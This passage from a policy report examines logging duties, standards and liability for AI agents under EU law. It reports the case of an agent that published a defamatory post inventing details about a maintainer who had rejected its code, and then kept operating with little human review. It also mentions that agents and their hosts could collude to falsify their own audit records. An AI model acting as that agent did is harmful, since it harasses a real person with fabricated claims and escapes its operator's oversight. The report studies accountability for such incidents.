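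#### How long to keep it

Article 19 requires the builder to keep the automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer. Each has to keep only the logs it controls, so the duty would fall mainly on the operator for software like OpenClaw, which stores its records on the operator's disk, and mainly on the hosting company for a hosted agent.

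The AI Act's default is to keep logs for at least six months, but other laws, particularly data protection law, can set a different period. An operator therefore can't cite the Act to refuse every erasure request. Keeping the log's structure for six months while destroying the encryption keys for individual messages might satisfy both laws, though this is untested.

Neither article applies to a company that only supplies the model, so it can delete its copy of the logs after 30 days without breaching either, even when the agent is high-risk. An operator who relied on that copy would have no log for the last five months of the required period. OpenClaw's defaults would also fall far short of the requirement.

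#### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the Act don't yet require anyone to keep an agent's logs, though other laws, such as the rules for banks, may. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Many descriptions of the Act, including Sharif's, give the logging duty's original start date of August 2026.

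Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly. For an agent built on a closed model, this could lead to a dispute over whether a new model behind the same endpoint counts as such a change. The evidence would be in the agent's logs, which an exempt builder would have had no duty to keep.

#### What the model provider has to disclose

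The duties of model providers are already in force. Since August 2, 2025, Article 53 has required companies that offer general-purpose models to give documentation to builders who want to use them. (Models that were on the market before then have until August 2, 2027.) The documentation has to be good enough for a builder to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet the builder's own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents:

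- the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date and licence
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the types of input and output and their maximum size
- how it interacts with outside software, and the tools needed to integrate it
- information about the training data, including its type and origin

Providers may protect trade secrets, but they must keep their documentation up to date. Replacing the model would presumably require an update, but a routing fault, a new filter or an extra line in a hidden prompt might not. The documentation isn't required to include copies of past requests or the model's reasoning, so it wouldn't help much in reconstructing an incident.

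Article 25 will strengthen the position of a builder of a high-risk agent by requiring the builder and the suppliers of the system's components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the builder needs to comply. The builder could use that agreement to ask for notice of model changes, longer retention and help after an incident. This duty is among those postponed to 2027 and 2028, but a builder is free to negotiate such terms now.

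### Standards for agent logs

The Act doesn't specify a format, so builders may look to technical standards. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, also includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Builders currently don't have to follow any of these documents unless a contract refers to it.

| Document or programme | Status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
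| ISO/IEC 24970, on logging in AI systems | Reached the draft international standard stage in 2025 | Voluntary |
| *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif) | Individual draft submitted to the IETF; the March version expired on September 29, 2026 | None |
| Architecture for agent auditing (Kuehlewind and Birkholz) | Individual draft submitted to the IETF; the May version expired on November 19, 2026 | None |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | A programme of work launched in February 2026 | Voluntary |
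| Companion report to the Singapore Consensus | Published in July 2026 | Expert advice |

ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI systems in general, not only agents. Following even a finished ISO standard would not by itself prove that a builder had complied with the AI Act. The Act presumes that a system complies because it follows a standard only if the European Commission has listed that standard in the EU's Official Journal as a European harmonised standard, and only for the requirements the standard covers.

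NIST, the US standards institute, runs its AI agent initiative through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. The identity work matters for logging because a record has to show which agent acted and for whom. But the initiative is not itself a logging standard that builders could follow.

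The Singapore Consensus came out of a May 2026 meeting, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Bengio and colleagues describe its main report as a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document". The companion report draws on the practices of leading developers and lists auditability as the third of ten principles, after least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs) and traceable identity. It assigns responsibility to developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects.

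The IETF develops many of the internet's technical standards, but anyone can submit a draft to it, and drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them. Sharif intended *Agent Audit Trail* to become a standard, while Kuehlewind and Birkholz intended their draft only as an informational document, which wouldn't be a standard even if published.

The two drafts differ on who should write the record. In Sharif's format, signatures are optional and use the agent's own key. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want the auditing service to be separate from the agent, because an agent that records itself can't provide proof that an outsider has to accept. They allow the agent's host program to do the recording but warn that it might collude with the agent, so they recommend an independent recorder or a public transparency log.

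Kuehlewind and Birkholz also propose four types of record. Interaction records hold prompts and approvals, action records hold what happened at the tool or service, and delegation records show who passed authority to whom. Authorization transition records list every change in the agent's permissions, including grants, restrictions and expiry dates. A standing permission to answer suppliers without asking would therefore have its own record.

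## Who answers for an agent whose model cannot be inspected

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires a human who can show they understand the change. The agent then searched for information about him online and published a 1,100-word post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

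Nobody knew who was running the agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts about the case, Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it "in theory", but that finding the computer it runs on is impossible in practice. Anyone can install OpenClaw without registering, and Moltbook, the social network for agents, required only an unverified X account.

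Shambaugh then asked for help analysing the agent's activity and, using a method from Robert Lehmann, downloaded its public record from GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code. The account had been active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't show whether a person had ordered the attack.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, to blog often, and to set up its own scheduled jobs. When it reported a comment on its work, they usually answered something like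 "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack they told it to act more professionally and left it running for six more days.

### Who held the records

The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The table lists who would have held evidence and includes account details that such companies normally keep, whether or not anyone asked for them in this case.

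| Holder | Likely records | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | The agent's code, comments and blog files; sign-in details | Shambaugh copied the public activity and asked GitHub not to delete the account |
| Model providers | Requests and replies; billing details | Split between companies, each with its own deletion period |
| Server host | The customer's name and payment details | Available only if the host released them |
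| Operator | Session transcripts, messages to the agent, earlier versions of SOUL.md | The operator deleted the machines |

GitHub, the server host or a model provider could perhaps have identified the operator, if the account details were genuine and the company had a legal reason to release them. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt.

Identifying the operator would not have settled who wrote the agent's instructions. The SOUL.md file in the operator's statement described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to stand down if it was right. Some lines have human spelling mistakes, and others read like a model's writing. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction, a 20% chance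 that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was only pretending to be an agent.

A version history of SOUL.md could have shown when each line appeared, and the session transcripts could have shown whether a message from the operator came just before the post. But the operator, who alone held all of this evidence and had the most to lose from it, deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. According to the agent's GitHub profile, quoted in Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the deletion left the agent's internal structure "unrecoverable". Shah and Kathrotia's transfer records would not have helped, because their threat model excludes an operator who can rewrite the log.

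Shambaugh contrasts the agent with the news site Ars Technica, which covered the story using AI-fabricated quotes attributed to him. The site withdrew the article and its reporter apologised. Readers knew whom to blame, and the site had a reputation to protect.

### A correct context and a harmful reply

The Rathbun case is a poor test of who should answer for the model, because the instructions in SOUL.md may explain much of what happened. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent behaves badly despite good instructions.

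Suppose a home-care company uses an agent to send its clients medication reminders. The company bought the scaffold from a builder, and the agent runs on a closed model. A request to the model contains a client's correct prescription of one tablet a day and a rule to copy doses exactly, with no text from outsiders. The model returns a message telling the client to take three tablets, the scaffold sends it, and the client ends up in hospital.

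Suppose an agent sends a reminder with the wrong dose one morning, and its log is complete and unaltered. An investigator sends the same request 500 times and gets the correct dose every time. The model could still have caused the error, because its true error rate could be about 0.6%, enough for six wrong doses a day if the company sends 1,000 reminders. The evidence also fits a fault on the provider's servers that morning, a filter, hidden instructions or leftover server state, none of which would appear in the text of the request.

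#### The operator chose the permissions

Shambaugh wants operators to be liable for what their agents do. In this example, the operator is the home-care company, which let the agent send medical instructions without a person checking them. The company could not have prevented the model's mistake, but it could have kept the mistake from reaching the client. The client also knows who the company is, and the company can buy insurance.

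The best objection to making the agent's operator responsible is that it could neither see nor repair the defect. Even 500 test runs might not have revealed it. If only operators paid damages, the provider would have less reason to keep evidence or fix the defect.

Shambaugh quotes a comment from the Rathbun agent's own account with a weaker objection, that a boss who corrects an employee only after the event is less responsible than one who urged restraint beforehand. This seems backwards, because the operator had let the agent publish without review, and a late correction doesn't excuse that choice.

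#### Only the provider can inspect the model

Only the provider could check which server handled the request, whether a fault was active and how the model's internal state led to three tablets. It could also correct the fault for every customer. A rule that made the provider pay would put the cost on the company best able to prevent a repeat. The EU's new product liability rules partly reflect this reasoning, since they can make the supplier of a defective component liable.

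But the provider didn't decide to send the message unread. It receives text from many scaffolds and may not know which replies go straight to patients. If the provider always paid, operators could save money by removing human checks. In the Rathbun case, a claimant would first have had to find out which provider's model wrote the post.

#### Each party answers for what it controls

The home-care company would answer for letting the agent send messages unsupervised. The builder would answer for the approval settings, the log and any missing safeguard, such as a fixed rule that compares the dose in each outgoing message with the prescription. The provider would answer for whether it ran the model it advertised, announced changes and kept records.

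Singapore's governance framework for agents and the companion report to the Singapore Consensus both lean this way. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) describes Singapore's framework as combining limits built into the design, accountable humans, technical controls and responsibility for end users.

This approach matches the evidence best because each party has to account for something it can document. Its weakness is that every party might show it did its job, leaving nobody to compensate the client in hospital. The builder may have followed normal practice, the company may have used the recommended settings, and the provider may have served the right model with no known fault.

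#### Consequential agents should run on inspectable models

If the home-care agent had run on downloadable weights, an auditor could have loaded the same model, repeated the request under the recorded settings and examined the model's activations. If the error recurred, that would suggest a problem in the weights. Otherwise, the serving software would be a more likely cause.

Even with the weights, researchers can't reliably say why a model produced a particular sentence. The rule would also have to cover the servers. The lab in *Agents of Chaos* used an open-weight model through its developer's service and still could not tell what had cut off Quinn's replies. An operator who runs the model at home is beyond any provider's control. Shambaugh thinks safety filters are important at the major labs but useless against open models on personal computers.

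The most workable arrangement for the client is probably to claim the full amount from a party they can identify. That party can then recover a share from the others. The logs matter more for dividing the costs afterwards than for the client's claim. Requiring inspectable models makes most sense where a single error can injure someone and nobody can check each message.

### Whether the shares can add up

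Tibebu and Shemtaga turn the gap left by divided duties into a theorem. They describe people and AI agents as parties in a causal model, in which each party's actions can affect the others and the outcome. They then set four requirements for dividing responsibility:

- **Attributability:** only a party that causally affected the outcome can have a share.
- **Foreseeability:** a party's share can't exceed the probability it could have given the outcome when it acted.
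- **Non-vacuity:** at least one party's share reaches a set minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops in which people and agents respond to one another. Rathbun and its operator formed such a loop, because the operator read the agent's reports and sent back short instructions.

Two measures determine an agent's autonomy here. Executive autonomy is how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Multiplying them gives a number between 0 and 1, and Λ is the lowest such number among the AI agents in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee an outcome produced by the loop with a probability above 1 − Λ. The shares of n members can then total at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever

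Λ > 1 − 1/n

where n is the size of the smallest loop that includes both people and AI agents.

For one operator and one agent, the threshold is 0.5. Suppose the agent's executive autonomy is 0.9 and its epistemic autonomy is 0.8, so Λ is 0.72. Each party can then bear at most 0.28 of the responsibility. Even if both bear the maximum, 0.44 is assigned to nobody, and the agent, which can't pay damages, bears half of the rest.

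More logging can't close this gap, according to the theorem, but narrower permissions can. If the operator had to approve every public post and executive autonomy fell to 0.4, Λ would be 0.32. Each party could then bear a share of up to 0.68, and the shares could add up to 1.

The contradiction follows from attributability, foreseeability and completeness, without using non-vacuity. Relaxing completeness, so that only a fraction γ of the responsibility has to be assigned, moves the threshold to 1 − γ/n but doesn't remove it.

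The argument depends mostly on the foreseeability requirement, which is hard to accept. Suppose two surgeons both know that an operation carries a 1% risk of death. If the patient died, the requirement would let them bear at most 2% of the responsibility between them, so completeness fails even when no AI is involved. The requirement would also reduce a gambler's responsibility for a disaster because it had been unlikely.

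The argument for the 1 − Λ limit also has a gap. In the proof sketch, the researchers show that each member has limited information about the outcome and conclude that each must give it a limited probability. This doesn't follow, because an operator who can't see today's run but knows that the agent insults somebody nine days in ten can predict an insult with 90% confidence. The results from the researchers' 3,000 simulated groups were consistent with the theorem, but the simulations don't test whether its requirements are reasonable.

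The result is still useful because it lists what a liability rule might have to give up. Strict liability gives up foreseeability, so a company can owe damages for harm it could not have predicted. Joint and several liability lets an injured person, such as the client, claim the full amount from any one of several responsible parties, even if the shares of responsibility assigned to each party don't add up to the whole. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine as a precedent for the shared forms of accountability they consider necessary above the threshold.

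### What an auditor can conclude from different kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for giving auditors deeper access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests and read the replies. White-box access includes the weights and internal activations, so an auditor can run stronger attacks, study how the model works and fine-tune it. The paper also asks for "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, deployment details and internal test results. It proposes technical, physical and legal safeguards so that companies can open their systems to auditors without losing control of the weights.

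The table applies these levels to the wrong dose.

| Access | What the auditor could find out | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | How often the current service gives a wrong dose | Whether the same system answered that morning |
| White-box | Whether these weights tend to make the error, and which inputs make it more likely | Whether the server used these weights and ran them correctly |
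| Documentary, including server records | Which version and settings handled the request, and whether a fault was known | Why the model chose those words, and whether the records are complete |

No single level of access is enough to investigate an incident. Access to documentation would probably help most at the start, because it shows which model version the auditor should inspect. An auditor with white-box access to the wrong version could produce a detailed but irrelevant explanation.

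The case of xAI's chatbot Grok shows how missing version information hampers regulators. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a bipartisan group of US state attorneys general demanded corrections. But according to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which one xAI later deployed to fix the problem. They also report that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires companies to disclose and justify substantial modifications. Such a disclosure gives an auditor a date to investigate, but a brief routing fault might not count as a substantial modification.

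Access has improved since 2024, mostly where companies have agreed to it. METR's investigators read OpenAI's transcripts, including the agents' full reasoning, but could not run experiments on the main model involved.

Under the voluntary White House accord of September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

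These auditors could matter to people who build on closed models, because three of the companies supply the models behind most leading agents. But an auditor checking a provider's controls might confirm that it keeps good records of model changes without ever looking up the request that led to the wrong dose. To help the home-care company, the auditor would need the right to examine individual requests and report the result to the customer.

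### What agent developers disclose

A company choosing a medication agent would find little published evidence about its safety. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 kinds of information about each of 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The information included each agent's models, approval requirements, monitoring and outside testing.

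They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety (56%), and for 227 of all 1,350 entries. If both counts used the same definition, only about 8% of the entries on other subjects were empty, which would mean developers described their products fairly well but not their safety. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30 agents. An evaluation of the underlying model can't replace these, because it doesn't test the scaffold's permissions, memory or approval settings.

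An empty entry doesn't prove that a developer did no testing. Staufer and colleagues used public information and didn't test the agents. They recorded "none found" separately from a confirmed absence. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. About a quarter replied in some form, and four provided substantive comments.

Nearly all the agents depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so in most incidents one of three companies holds the evidence about the model, even if another company sells the product. If those three changed what they disclose, most of the market would be affected at once.

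The index covers products that were publicly available by the end of 2025 and needed no software engineering to set up. It is more informative about large commercial agents than about scaffolds that individuals build themselves.

### Identifiers and account closure

Most agents in the index didn't tell users or third parties by default that they were AI. But that disclosure would have been little help to Shambaugh, who already knew that MJ Rathbun was an agent and needed a way to trace it to a person.

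Shambaugh calls for rules on AI identification, operator liability and ownership tracing that platforms would have to enforce. GitHub, for example, could require each agent account to have a verified operator, show the public only an identifier, and release the operator's name on a court order. The agent could sign its posts with a key linked to that identifier, so that nobody else could easily post in its name. Shapira and colleagues note that NIST's agent initiative lists identity and authorisation among its priorities.

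Identifiers have drawbacks. A register of operators would attract attackers, and some people have good reasons to publish anonymously. An operator who wanted to harass somebody could also run the agent through an ordinary human account. The system would work best against careless operators, and Rathbun's operator may have been one.

When Shambaugh appealed for the operator to come forward, he asked anyone claiming to be the operator to prove ownership by posting a unique key from one of the agent's accounts. Any platform could easily use this check. It proves that the person controls the account, but not who they are or who controlled it on the day of the attack.

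Model providers can act without a public identifier, because they can refuse service. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, one user's account of running OpenClaw, says that Anthropic bans customers who use OpenClaw with an ordinary subscription. The user therefore paid for API access. This is a customer's description, not Anthropic's terms, but it suggests that a provider can restrict which scaffolds use its models.

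Closing the operator's account would have been a weak remedy in the Rathbun case, since it would have come after the harm and the operator could have continued with another provider or a model on their own computer. Searching stored replies might have helped more. The provider whose model wrote the attack could have looked for sentences from the post and found the account that received them, but only while it still held the text. OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep replies for 30 days at most, and don't keep them at all under a zero-retention agreement.

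Before closing an account after an incident, a provider should preserve the exchanges and tell the operator how to export their own records. Otherwise the closure could remove evidence that the injured person needs.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives injured people a way to obtain such evidence. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market or into service after that date. A person can't normally sue a company under a directive alone, so the home-care client would depend on the law their country has passed. Older products stay under the previous rules unless somebody substantially modifies them, so the dispute about endpoint changes under the AI Act could arise here too.

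The Directive treats software as a product, including software that customers use over a network. The builder of the medication agent would count as its manufacturer. Components include connected digital services that the product needs to work, so the model provider could be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. The home-care company would not be liable under the Directive merely for using the agent, though it might be if it had substantially modified the agent. Its duty to take care of its clients comes from other national law.

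The client would have to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, not that anyone was negligent. Even that could be difficult with a closed model, and the Directive has two rules that help.

The first concerns evidence. A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds if the client presents enough to make the claim plausible, such as the prescription, the message and the hospital record. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The order might cover the builder's log of the request and the provider's server records for that morning.

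The other rule concerns the burden of proof. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the client has shown that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

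A message with three times the prescribed dose might well count as an obvious malfunction, in which case the client could win without anyone discovering why the model wrote it. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the client can claim the full amount from any of them. The builder would therefore have a strong reason to keep good logs, because it could use them to show that the model received the right prescription and to help recover money from the provider.

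The outcome is less clear if the provider deleted its copy on schedule before anyone asked for it. A court can order a company to disclose only evidence at its disposal, and deleting data after 30 days is ordinary practice. Preserving the exchange early therefore matters even in a country with the new law. A provider might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that the Directive generally allows.

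The Directive doesn't cover many of the losses agents cause. It compensates only individuals, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes, so it wouldn't cover PocketOS's deleted database. It also doesn't cover pure financial loss, such as the manufacturer's loss from its leaked prices. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so someone harmed by a home-built agent could have no scaffold manufacturer to sue.

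Damage to reputation isn't on the list, so someone in Shambaugh's position would normally have to rely on defamation law. To sue the operator, they would first need the operator's name.
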